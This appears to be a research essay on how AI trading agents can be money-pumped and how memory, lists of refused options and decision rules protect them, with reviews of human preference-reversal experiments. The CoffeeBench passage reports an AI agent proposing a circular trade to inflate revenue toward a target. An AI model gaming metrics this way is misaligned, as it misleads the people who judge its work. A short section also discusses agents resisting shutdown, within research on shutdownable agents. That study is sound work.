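The entries on the list have to include money. Suppose the dealer charges $20 for the first swap and then offers the egg back for free. If the entry is just "egg", the free offer looks as good as what the agent gave up, and the agent accepts. The entry should be something like "the egg, with no fees paid", and in Tuesday's session the agent should treat the new offer as the egg with $20 gone. The list should record only what the agent has gained or paid in this chain of trades, not its account balance. If the agent sold an unrelated item for $500 on Monday night, comparing balances would make Tuesday's offer look better than Monday's egg.

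An agent with transitive preferences can keep its list of rejected options short. If it has turned down the egg and later turns down the egg with $5, it can delete the egg from the list, because anything worse than the egg is also worse than the egg with $5. If every option is some sum of money plus either the egg or the album, the list needs only two entries, the best egg option and the best album option the agent has turned down. The agent would need to remember much more to spot a long cycle in its history of trades.

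The list also restricts the agent. Suppose it keeps the egg in January and turns down the album with $100. In June the best offer is the album with $80. The policy rules this out indefinitely, although the owner has no preference between that and the egg, so she loses nothing by her own standards. But if she needs cash in June and would now like to part with the egg, the list reflects preferences she no longer has. The agent should therefore clear the list whenever she changes her instructions. A dealer could also abuse the policy to discourage the agent from buying albums elsewhere. He could make one generous offer that he hopes the agent will refuse, and if it does, it would then turn down every less generous offer from his competitors.

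### A rule that needs no list

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler rule for agents with gaps in their preferences: trade only for something strictly better than what you hold. The agent with the egg does not prefer the album, so it keeps the egg and the pump never starts. The rule depends only on what the agent holds and what the dealer offers now, so it works even if the agent's memory is wiped between Monday and Tuesday.

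Thornley objects that trading only for something strictly better forgoes free gains. Suppose the dealer offers the album for the egg, and will then give the egg and $20 for the album. An agent following this rule refuses the album and keeps the egg, when it could have had the egg and $20. The policy of refusing anything worse than an option already turned down does not prevent this either, since the agent has not yet turned down the egg and $20 when it refuses the album.

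Thornley therefore suggests a broader rule, which he calls the Caprice Rule after a rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. Imagine the agent has a group of advisers, each with a complete ranking of the options. It prefers one option to another only if no adviser ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers, and it chooses freely among the rest. The rule implies the policy about options already turned down. It also implies that the agent will not settle for anything worse than an option it will be able to get later.

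| Rule | If the dealer will sell the egg back for $20 | If the dealer will give the egg back with $20 | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin when there is no preference | Ends with the egg and $20 less, one time in four | Ends with only the egg, half the time | What it holds and the current offer |
| Trade only for something strictly better | Keeps the egg | Keeps the egg and misses the $20 | What it holds and the current offer |
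| Refuse anything worse than an option already turned down | Ends with the egg or the album, and pays nothing | May end with only the egg | Also what it has turned down |
| Caprice Rule | Ends with the egg or the album, and pays nothing | Ends with the album, or with the egg and $20 | Also which offers are coming |

An owner who only wants to avoid losses should probably choose the second rule, because it takes the fewest resources to run and a faulty memory store cannot break it. The list of refused options gives the agent more freedom. It can move between the egg and the album without risk, and it will sometimes come across the extra $20 by chance. To get the $20 reliably, the agent would need to know that the offer is coming, which it can't learn from a record of its past trades unless the same dealer has made the same offers before.

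### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen extends the idea to decision trees of any size, including trees with chance events, and to agents that plan in different ways. He starts from a rule that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes for choosing from a single menu. The agent strikes out every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then strikes out any option it finds exactly as good as one it has already struck out. Bradley calls this rule Strong Maximality and proves that it leaves at least one option on every menu if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, and that it can leave none if they are not.

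Strong Maximality has no memory, so it does not stop the egg pump. When the agent holds the album, it permits both keeping the album and paying to have the egg back. Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality adds the condition that no other plan that is acceptable now was more choiceworthy at an earlier point. At the start, ending with the egg and $20 less was worse than keeping the egg, while ending with the album was not worse than any other plan. So once the agent holds the album, the added condition rules out paying for the egg. Like Thornley's policy, this condition only breaks ties between options that are otherwise acceptable.

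Petersen's main results concern whether an agent that follows this rule can end up with something worse than it could have had. The first case is an agent that makes a new plan at every node, which led the naive professor to pay in the standard pump. If the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and nothing is left to chance, whatever it finds acceptable now it will still find acceptable later, and it will never accept a plan that it would have rejected earlier. So it only reaches endings that were acceptable from the start. The same holds with chance events if their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

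He finds that Strong Maximality does not guarantee this for an agent that reasons backward, even if the agent knows the whole tree. Dynamic Strong Maximality does, and with backward reasoning it works even when probabilities depend on the agent's later plans. Foresight therefore does not fully replace comparing the present choice with earlier ones.

When there are chance events, the proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the decision tree. A human's preferences may drift over a month of trading, but an AI agent's may change suddenly if someone replaces the underlying model or edits its instructions. The proofs no longer cover the agent after such a change.

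### Whether gaps close over time

Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps have a reason to get rid of them. Wentworth had previously argued the opposite, and says another researcher, Nate Soares, persuaded him otherwise.

In their example, two people choose a pizza together, and either can veto a swap. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Wentworth vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would rather have pepperoni.

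They could sign a contract in advance in which Wentworth gives up his first veto and Lorell gives up his second. If they expect many more offers of the second kind than the first, this is a bad deal for Lorell, who will lose a lot of anchovy. They can fix this by making the contract random. Suppose that they expect 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 90 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni, each involving a different pizza. Wentworth gives up his veto for certain, and Lorell gives up his with a probability of one in three. On average, 30 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 30 change from anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves them with as much anchovy as before, 30 fewer mushroom pizzas and 30 more pepperoni. Both are better off.

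Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these will tend to commit or modify itself until it behaves as though it were maximising a single utility function. If they are right, the agent will then need to remember only the contract rather than the options it has turned down, because a complete and transitive ranking has no cycles.

Thornley replies that they assume an agent that trades only for something strictly better. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows the offers will at least swap mushroom for anchovy without any contract. It may then stop at anchovy, but it will not end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. An agent that does not know about the later offers will not realise that it has missed anything, so nothing pushes it to change its preferences. He compares this agent to someone who did not buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

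The remaining case is a designer with foresight who builds an agent that lacks it. Thornley accepts that the designer might then want to close the gap, but only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose that the agent will choose once between A and B, picking A with probability *p*. Half the time, taking B would have led to an improved A, and half the time, taking A would have led to an improved B. The chance of missing out is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever the value of *p*. If the odds are 60 to 40 in favour of the improved A, the designer can reduce the chance to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. Reducing it further requires an agent that can look ahead.

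Wentworth responded that an agent can look ahead well and still not know which trades it will be able to make, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the real world. This seems true of marketplaces. Thornley thinks the Caprice Rule still works, because the agent can treat each uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is an even chance that the dealer will later offer the egg plus a dollar for the album. Swapping the egg for the album is then a gamble between ending up with the album and ending up with the egg plus a dollar, and the agent may have a preferential gap between that gamble and the egg.

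Another commenter thought that the agent should take the gamble, because the result is never worse than the egg and is sometimes better. Thornley answered that a general principle of this kind would give the agent cyclic preferences. The agent would have to prefer the album to a coin toss between the album less $1 and the egg plus $1, and prefer that coin toss to the egg. By the same principle, it would have to prefer the egg to a coin toss between the egg less $1 and the album plus $1, and prefer that coin toss to the album. An agent that adopted the principle to do better in choices involving its preferential gaps would become much easier to exploit.

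The gaps might also close without any contract. Wentworth suggested that the Caprice Rule adds a preference every time the agent makes an arbitrary choice. For example, once the agent has taken the album instead of the egg, it will keep the album when someone offers the egg for $20. An observer who saw only that choice would conclude that the agent prefers the album. After enough trades, the agent might behave as though it had complete preferences.

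Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and his answer depends on what the agent knows. If the agent knows the whole decision tree, it picks one of several acceptable endings at the start, and following through doesn't make the others unacceptable. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that has no preference between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but its choice was still arbitrary.

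He accepts that unexpected offers can lead to some trammelling, because the agent may have to refuse one option in favour of another that it does not prefer. But the trammelling is limited. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. Then the agent can always choose any of the best options from each class. If one class is eggs and the other is albums, the agent will reject worse offers of each over time, but it will never have to favour the best egg over the best album.

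This limit depends on the classes being separate, and with ordinary gaps they often aren't. The album with a million dollars is better than both the album alone and the egg, so it is comparable to each, but the album alone and the egg are not comparable to each other. When adding enough money to one option makes it better than the other, the options do not sort into separate classes, and the proof does not apply.

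The limit is more likely to apply to the preferential gaps that Thornley wants, because his aim is to design agents that do not resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that an agent has no preference between running for a short time and a long time. If the agent can compare any two trajectories of the same length, each length is a class of its own, and the limit holds.

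Wentworth still objected that if the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences, the trammelling has only moved to the first step. For shutdown, he wants to know whether the agent will ever spend resources on getting someone to press the button or on preventing it. Petersen answered that having several acceptable plans gives the agent no reason to shift the odds between them, and that other parts of Thornley's proposal are meant to deal with its actual behaviour. Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to preserve them, because turning a gap into a preference will not make it choose anything it currently disprefers.

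Whether the gaps last matters a great deal for shutdown but much less for protection against money pumps. An agent becomes harder to pump if its gaps close consistently. The owner of the egg may even prefer an agent that has settled, arbitrarily and permanently, on keeping the album.

### Cyclic preferences

The policy should also be tested on the professor, because her preferences are cyclic. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A and swaps it for C, so A goes on her list of rejected options. The dean then offers B. She prefers B to C, but she has to refuse it because it is worse than A, and B goes on the list too. When the dean next offers A-minus in exchange for C, the policy rules out both taking A-minus, which is worse than A, and keeping C, which is worse than B.

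Thornley's proof does not cover this case because he assumes transitive preferences. The professor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle is also a problem for Strong Maximality. If she applies it to all three contracts, she has to reject all of them because each is worse than another.

The order of the offers determines whether the policy leaves her an option. If she commits to following it, the policy protects her in the Upfront Money Pump, because she holds A throughout and the policy never rules out A. In the standard pump, the same commitment leaves her with no option that the policy allows.

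The outcome at a dead end depends on the program's fallback rule. If the program falls back on the agent's preferences, the professor keeps C for now, accepts B the next time the dean offers it, and then pays for A-minus, so the list has only delayed the loss. If the program falls back on keeping whatever it holds, she stays with C and pays nothing. But then the fallback, not the list, protects her money, and it does so by refusing trades she would prefer to make. Wentworth's rule doesn't help either, because every swap in the cycle is for something strictly better.

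A short list of refused options is therefore enough to protect an agent whose preferences are transitive but have gaps, as long as the list persists across sessions and the agent can always keep what it has. An agent with cyclic preferences also needs a way to override a preference when the list rules out every option.

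## Experiments in which people were pumped and could remember it

People can also have circular preferences, and since the 1960s psychologists and economists have run money pumps on some of them. The subjects remembered their trades, so these experiments show how well memory protects against a pump. Most of the experiments use preference reversal, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected.

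A typical experiment offers a safe bet and a long shot. The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people prefer the safe bet when they must pick one. But when asked for the lowest price they would sell each bet for, they might say $3 for the safe bet and $5 for the long shot. A dealer can then sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3, leaving them with no bet and $2 less.

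Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported preference reversals in 1971, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. In one of their experiments, 42.5 percent of the answers fitted the pattern and only 3.1 percent showed the opposite conflict, according to the review *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003). The economists Grether and Plott suspected that subjects with no money at stake were answering carelessly, and they ran experiments designed to discredit the finding, reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). But reversals appeared in 70 percent of choices of the safe bet when the bets were for real money, and in 56 percent when subjects got a flat $7.

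Most of these people do not have cyclic preferences like those of the professor in Gustafsson's story. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced the conflict mainly to people overpricing long shots. They examined 620 reversals in which the subject also chose between each bet and a sum of money that lay between the subject's prices for the two bets. The choices were cyclic in only 10 percent of these reversals. In about two thirds, the subject took the money over the long shot after pricing the long shot higher. So an agent whose choices are never cyclic can still be open to a pump if it sometimes chooses and sometimes quotes prices, as a purchasing agent does.

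### A student who noticed and sold anyway

In May 1968, the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a college student after one of these experiments. Part of the recording is available on Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. The student had chosen between the two bets above, with points in place of cents. He chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

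In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, the experimenter talks a participant through the trades. He agrees to pay 550 points for the long shot, and then to swap it for the safe bet. "I'm losing money," he says. She offers him 401 points for the safe bet, and he replies, "Well certainly," which leaves him 149 points down.

He foresaw the loss before the last trade and made the trade anyway. This was sensible by his own standards, because he thought the bet was worth less than 401 points and refusing would not have recovered his 550 points. The professor pays for her old contract at the third offer for much the same reason.

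Lichtenstein then pressed him to change one of his answers. He could have lowered his price for the long shot to 399, but he thought it was worth more. He could also have chosen the long shot, but he said he would be happier playing the safe bet. He admitted that his answers didn't fit together, but he hadn't settled on a change when the interview ended.

He made a correctable mistake in pricing the long shot. He explained that he had about a one-in-three chance of winning, and that 550 was about a third of 1,600. This leaves out the 25-in-36 chance of losing 150 points, which brings the average down to about 385, slightly below the average for the safe bet. He remembered all his trades, but he needed this calculation to see which answer to change.

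### Pumping people for real money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, carried out the trades with real money. Subjects chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, and later did it all again. In one treatment, the experimenter told them that he could make any trade with them that their answers allowed, but did not mention a money pump. At the end of each run, he took them once round the circle for every pair on which their answers conflicted. The losses came out of a starting stake of $7. A comparison group gave the same answers and played one of them for real, but nobody pumped them. Braga gives these averages:

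| Group | Reversals per subject, first run | Second run | Gap between the two prices in a reversal, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Each trip round the circle costs the subject the difference between the prices. Multiplying the averages suggests that subjects in the pumped group lost nearly $8 each in the first run and a little under $3 in the second.

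Braga concludes that being exploited makes people less inconsistent. The number of reversals fell by a third in the pumped group and by only a ninth in the group that wasn't pumped. But the pumped group started with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other group, so some of the fall may be a return to normal. The evidence on the size of the reversals is a little stronger, since it nearly halved in the pumped group and fell by less than a third in the other. Even after losing money on these same bets, the average subject could still be exploited on more than one pair in six.

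One could object that the experimenter sold people bets at the lowest price they would *sell* them for, which is often more than they would pay. Berg and her co-authors also asked for prices in a way that avoided this problem, and got much the same results.

### Repeating the pump until it stops working

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested the money pump on its own. Each of the 83 subjects saw three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and gave a preference and a "fair" price for each bet, knowing they would have to make any trade that followed from their answers. If the answers conflicted, the experimenter led them through a circle of trades, kept the money they lost, and asked about the same pair again until their answers no longer conflicted.

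On the first pair, 29 of the 83 subjects reversed. They took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop, so a typical one lost money once or twice.

The experiment also suggests that people learned something about money pumps in general and applied it to new bets, although the numbers are small. On the second pair of bets, 5 of the 29 people who had lost money on the first pair reversed, as did 11 of the 54 who had been consistent. These rates are close even though the 29 had been the more inconsistent group to begin with. On the third pair, only 1 of the 40 people the experimenter had already pumped reversed, compared with 6 of the 43 he had never pumped.

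The subjects' learning may have been shallow. Nobody played the bets, so subjects could name any prices they liked without losing money, as long as the prices matched their choices. Braga therefore thinks the study provides little evidence about whether ordinary markets reduce preference reversal.

Later experiments tested whether this learning carries over to choices without a pump. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001) pumped people and then gave them hypothetical lotteries with no pump, in which the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, the learning did carry over, mainly because people put lower prices on the long shots.

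In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren taught subjects about money pumps with made-up examples instead of real losses, and this worked as well. This is encouraging for software agents because it suggests that the useful part of the experience might be an explanation that someone could write down and give to an agent that has never lost money.

Cherry and Shogren found that people who had gone through a real or hypothetical pump tended to value other low-probability lotteries less as well. This was an improvement if they had been overpricing those lotteries, but otherwise they would now sell them too cheaply.

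### Markets that don't pump anyone

Ordinary markets rarely take a person through a series of trades and back to where they started within a few minutes. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people sell the same bet five times in a row, without a money pump. In one version, the person with the lowest of five asking prices sold the bet at the second-lowest price. Among those who chose the safe bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75 percent in the first auction to 28 percent in the fifth. More people chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher, yet the total number of conflicts between choice and price still fell from 29 to 18 of 60 choices.

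Subjects might have been discovering what the bets were worth to them, but they might also have been copying the market price. Their asking prices tended to follow the previous market price, which in this kind of auction comes from the low end of the range. This pulls down high asking prices, and the highest are usually for the long shot.

Loomes and colleagues ran auctions in which the market price was the median of what the group asked or offered. The 175 participants, in groups of five or seven, traded a long shot (a 19 percent chance of £18) and a safe bet (an 81 percent chance of £4) over six rounds per auction. Based on selling prices, 59 people showed preference reversals in the first round and 61 in the last. Based on buying prices, 49 did in the first round and 53 in the last.

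These people learned the market price after every round and could remember it, but they couldn't tell from it that their answers conflicted. Someone who asks £5 for a bet that is worth £3 to him loses out only if the market price falls between the two. Nobody sold them the long shot and then bought the safe bet back, so they could keep both prices without the conflict ever costing them money.

Market experience may even have made participants slightly easier to pump. People usually ask more for a bet than they would pay for it. This protects them, because a dealer has to sell them the long shot at their buying price and buy the safe bet at their selling price. Over the six rounds, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, while the reversals continued.

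A reversal can also be a random mistake. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) compared people who answered questions about imaginary gambles with people who saw the gambles played out but received no money for them. Playing the gambles out changed the pattern of answers to one that stable preferences and random errors could explain, but the reversal rate barely changed, from 41 to 39 percent. A dealer can profit from random errors too, by running the cycle of trades in whichever direction the latest answers allow.

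Information about the bets might help more. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, let subjects watch the lotteries being played before they made any decisions, and the reversals disappeared without anyone having to lose money first.

### Remembering, repricing and refusing

Remembering the loss did little by itself to protect people. The student remembered everything and still made the last trade. Chu and Chu's subjects remembered their losses well enough to know they should change an answer, and they stopped losing money when they changed one.

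Changing the price protects against every dealer, because it removes the conflict that dealers exploit. Changing the choice works too, though the student wouldn't do that either. The agent then has to remember only the new price, or a rule that its prices must agree with its choices, and can forget who cheated it and how. But if the agent works out its prices from scratch in a new session, it may well make the old mistake again, so the new price or the rule needs to be in the memory store.

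Refusing to trade doesn't resolve the conflict. Berg's and Chu and Chu's subjects could not refuse, so these experiments can't show how well refusing works, though it is probably what protects most people in everyday life. Loomes and colleagues think that our immunity to confidence tricks depends less on consistent preferences than on simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by e-mail. In the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, one commenter similarly says that bidders in penny auctions seem to gradually realise they are losing money and leave. Ignoring strangers requires no record of past trades, but it also means ignoring honest sellers. Someone who has left one auction site may still overprice long shots on another.

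### The missing test on language-model agents

The obvious experiment is to take language-model agents through a cycle of offers, with and without a record of their earlier trades. A search found no published experiment that does this, although one may exist.

The closest result comes from *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy in which language-model agents run competing businesses. Two of them run coffee roasters, each with a target of $20,000 in revenue. On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggested to the other roaster that each buy the other's 30 kilos of coffee at $1,000 a kilo, with 90 days to pay. Each would record $30,000 in revenue and still have coffee to sell. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ran the other roaster, declined. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they made this kind of trade in all three runs.

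This trade is circular, but it isn't a money pump, because neither agent pays the other for something it could have kept for free. The trade misleads anyone who judges the businesses by their revenue. It also shows that an agent can understand and use a circular trade, which is some reason to think it could recognise one that was making it lose money.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) comes closer on memory. Its agents trade an asset for 30 periods and write notes to their later selves in every round. But the asset has a known final value of 14, and the experiment tests how the agents trade around that value, so no dealer leads them through a cycle of trades.

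Chu and Chu's design would suit the missing experiment on AI agents. The experimenter would ask an agent, in separate sessions, to choose between two bets and to price each one, then trade on its answers and repeat. Some agents would get no record, some a log of their trades, and some only a written explanation of money pumps, like Cherry and Shogren's subjects. The experimenter would count the rounds until each agent stopped losing money, and then try new bets. The agents should also be free to refuse trades, so that the experimenter can tell whether an agent that stops losing money has changed its prices or just stopped trading.

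## Trading cycles longer than the agent's memory

The people in these experiments went round a circle of trades in a few minutes, so they could easily remember where they had started. A circle with hundreds of steps is much harder to notice. The philosopher Warren Quinn described one in his puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. He gets $10,000 for each setting he turns it up, and he can never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up one more and take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would return all the money to have the device turned off.

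The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a case like this a "dynamic choice problem", where a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice looked right. Quinn's answer was a form of resolute choice, in which the man should plan to stop at a reasonable setting and stick to that plan when he gets there.

The man remembers everything, but he can't notice a problem by comparing each setting with the one before. He has to compare it with a much earlier setting. An agent that can look back over only a few trades can't make that comparison.

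### A ring of twelve options

Suppose there are *n* options, and an agent prefers option 2 to option 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to *n*, and also prefers 1 to *n*. It starts with option 1 and pays a fee each time it trades for the next option. It has a memory window of *w*, meaning that it remembers the last *w* options it held before its current one, and it refuses to pay to return to any of them.

After *n* − 1 trades, the agent holds option *n* and the dealer offers it option 1. Option 1 is the oldest of the agent's *n* − 1 earlier holdings, so the agent recognises it only if *w* is at least *n* − 1. If *w* is smaller, option 1 has dropped out of the window, and the agent pays to return to the option it started with.

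An agent with a memory window of 8 options can be led repeatedly around a ring of 12 options at a fee of $1 per trade. When it holds option 12, it remembers options 4 to 11, so it pays for option 1 and completes a lap that cost $12. It then remembers options 5 to 12, so it accepts when the dealer offers option 2. It will lose $12 on every lap without noticing. A window of 10 also fails, because the agent remembers only options 2 to 11 when the dealer offers option 1.

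With a window of 11, the agent remembers option 1 and refuses it, which limits its loss but doesn't prevent it. By then it has paid $11 and holds option 12, which it likes less than option 1, the option it started with. It could get option 1 back for another dollar.

The limit on the agent's losses rises with the length of the ring. On a ring of 1,001 options, the number of settings on Quinn's dial, an agent with a perfect memory would pay $1,000 before refusing a trade. A dealer who knows that an agent's memory window is *w* needs only a ring of *w* + 2 options to keep collecting fees forever.

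### Unrelated trades and disguised returns

The examples so far assume that the agent makes no other trades. A purchasing agent also buys paper and toner, and if its window covers all its recent trades, these purchases push older ones out. For the agent with a window of 11, one unrelated purchase per lap lets the dealer complete the ring. A window of 8 would fail to stop even the professor's circle of three contracts if she made seven other trades between giving up contract A and being offered it back. The dealer could supply those trades himself by selling her paper clips at cost.

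The agent could keep a separate memory window for each chain of swaps, so that unrelated trades, such as buying paper clips, would not count toward it. This is easy if the dealer swaps one option directly for the next. But the dealer could buy the agent's option 1 for cash on Monday and sell the agent option 2 for cash on Tuesday. The agent's records would then contain a sale and a purchase, and it would have to work out that they belong to the same chain.

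The agent also has to recognise an option it gave up when the dealer offers it again. After fees, the offer is option 1 minus $12, so a program that looks for an exact match will miss it. The dealer might also change the catalogue number or shorten the warranty by a day. So the agent should check whether the offer is worse than something it gave up.

This resembles the policy of refusing anything worse than an option already turned down, which led the professor into a dead end because her preferences were cyclic. To avoid that, "worse" has to mean the same option with something taken away, not just any option the agent likes less. The dealer could try to get around this by adding a free pen to option 1, so that it isn't worse in every respect. The agent should then ask whether it prefers the original option and its $12 to the new version with the pen. It can answer this despite its cyclic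 preferences, because the comparison doesn't involve the other options in the ring.

A good test also allows some trades back to an earlier option. If the dealer offers $15 and option 1 in exchange for option 12, the agent should accept, because it will have its original option and $4 more than it started with.

### What to store instead of a window

The agent could instead store a list of every option it has given up, a full record of its trades, or just the total fees it has paid.

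| What the agent stores | Size in the ring of twelve | Loss at $1 a trade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its last 8 holdings | 8 entries | $12 a lap, without end | Longer rings and unrelated trades |
| Every option it has given up | 11 entries | $11 | May block an option that the principal now wants back |
| A ledger of all its trades | At least 11 entries | $11, or less if a search finds the ring early | The agent has to search it |
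| Total fees, with a limit of $5 | One number | $5 | Blocks useful trades as well |

Unrelated trades can't displace anything from the list of options the agent has given up. The list grows with the number of different options the agent has held, so repeating the same cycle for years adds nothing to it.

A ledger takes more space because it records what the agent gave and got, the fee, the date and the counterparty for every trade. Only this record would let the principal see which preferences form the cycle and correct them.

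The running total is the only record that works equally well for rings of any length. With a limit of $5, the agent stops after five trades, whether the ring has 12 options or 1,001. But the total is the same for a circle of swaps as for five useful purchases, so the limit will sometimes stop an agent that is doing its job. The total also has to carry over between sessions. If it starts from zero every morning, the dealer can collect $5 a day.

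### Cheap and costly searches

To find a cycle in the ledger that the agent has already completed, a program only has to check whether the agent has held the offered option before, which takes very little time even with a million entries.

Finding cycles that a dealer could run, before anyone has run them, takes more work. Economists do this with shopping records. In 2011, Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the Money Pump Index, which measures the share of a consumer's spending that a dealer could extract by exploiting inconsistent purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) includes a three-purchase example, and two of the purchases are enough to show the idea. A consumer spends $11 on one basket of goods when a second basket costs $8. Later, when prices have changed, she spends $9 on the second basket when the first costs $7. Her choices imply that swapping the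 second basket for the first is worth at least $3 to her, and that swapping back is worth at least $2. A dealer could therefore take $5 from her on purchases of $20, which gives an index of 0.25.

The number of possible circles grows very quickly with the number of purchases. Kader calculates that 25 purchases allow about 1.18 trillion circles of ten purchases each. In 2013, Smeulders and colleagues proved that computing the average index over all of a consumer's circles is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the record grows. But they also found a fast way to compute the index for the worst circle by adapting a 1978 algorithm by Richard Karp, which finds the loop with the lowest average weight per step without listing every loop.

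An agent protecting its money mainly needs to know about the worst cycle, so it can use the search that needs little compute. The average matters more to researchers scoring how inconsistent a person is. Kader estimates the average by putting the purchases in a random order, linking every run of neighbouring purchases into a cycle, and adding all the remaining pairs. With 25 purchases, each random order gives 576 cycles. Short cycles turn up more often than long ones, so the method gives them less weight. It then repeats the process with new random orders.

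Kader tested this on the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks. The 396 inconsistent households had an average index of about 0.06, or six cents for every dollar spent in the circle. Their worst circles averaged about nine cents. The calculation took seconds, but it would work badly for someone whose choices were inconsistent only in very long circles, because a random order would rarely contain one. This didn't matter for the groceries, since all but one of the inconsistent households had a circle of two purchases. A dealer who deliberately built long circles would be harder to catch by sampling.

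Still, long rings usually contain short ones. Suppose the agent in the ring of twelve has a preference between any two options, even those that are not neighbours. If it prefers option 1 to option 3, then options 1, 2 and 3 form a ring of three. If it prefers 3 to 1, the dealer can skip option 2, which leaves a ring of eleven. Repeating this always leads to a ring of three. So before the agent makes any trades, a designer can find out whether its preferences are cyclic just by checking every set of three options, and a ring of twelve has 220 of these. The dealer may still prefer the long ring, because a ring of three fits inside the agent's window.

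The same argument applies to Quinn's dial. Suppose the man prefers every setting below 400 to setting 0, where the device is off and he has no money, but prefers 0 to 400. Then he prefers 399 to 0, 400 to 399, and 0 to 400. But his preference may well not switch at a single setting. Over a wide stretch of the dial, he may have no preference between the pain with the money and neither. If so, there may be no cycle of three, and a test of every set of three settings would miss the long cycle.

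A search of the ledger can also raise false alarms. A consumer's purchases may look inconsistent because the consumer had guests to feed that week. A purchasing agent's principal would have to say whether their own needs had changed.

### Sellers who exploit a short memory

Economists have also modelled markets in which traders have limited memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (2003), in *Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities*, use repeating patterns called De Bruijn sequences. One example is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, repeated forever. Anyone who remembers the last three numbers can always predict the next one. Someone who remembers only the last two can only guess, because 0 and 1 follow every pair equally often.

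In their main model, a seller commits to a sequence of prices and two buyers try to predict them. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, gives a numerical version. Both buyers need a service every day, which buyer 1 can get locally for 6 and buyer 2 for 4. A trip to the seller costs 3, and the buyers learn that day's price only after deciding whether to go. Each buyer knows how often each price has followed the latest run of prices, but buyer 1 can use only the last three prices and buyer 2 the last four.

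If the seller always charges the same price, he can earn at most 3 a day, by charging 3 and selling only to buyer 1. Instead, he repeats a cycle of sixteen prices, each of them 5 or 1, in which every possible run of four prices occurs exactly once. The last four prices are enough to predict the next one, but the last three are not. For example, a 1 always follows four 5s in a row, but after three 5s the next price is equally likely to be 5 or 1. Buyer 1 therefore expects an average price of 3 and comes every day. Buyer 2 comes only on the half of days when the price is 1, so the seller earns an average of 3.5 a day.

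Buyer 1 pays an average of 6 a day, including the trip, which is no more than he would pay by buying locally or at the constant price. So this isn't a money pump, but he would pay less if he could remember one more price. He would then come on the cheap days for a total of 4 and buy locally for 6 on the others, which averages 5. But the seller would then charge a constant price of 3, because no other pricing earns more when both buyers remember equally well, and buyer 1 would be back to paying 6.

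Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a market in which two producers must decide whether to hire a worker before they know their product's price. The price moves between one unit above the wage and two units below it, in a pattern that only the producer with the longer memory can follow. He produces only when the price is high and earns half a unit per period on average. The other expects to lose half a unit per period on average if he produces, so he stays out. If the price never changed, both would earn nothing.

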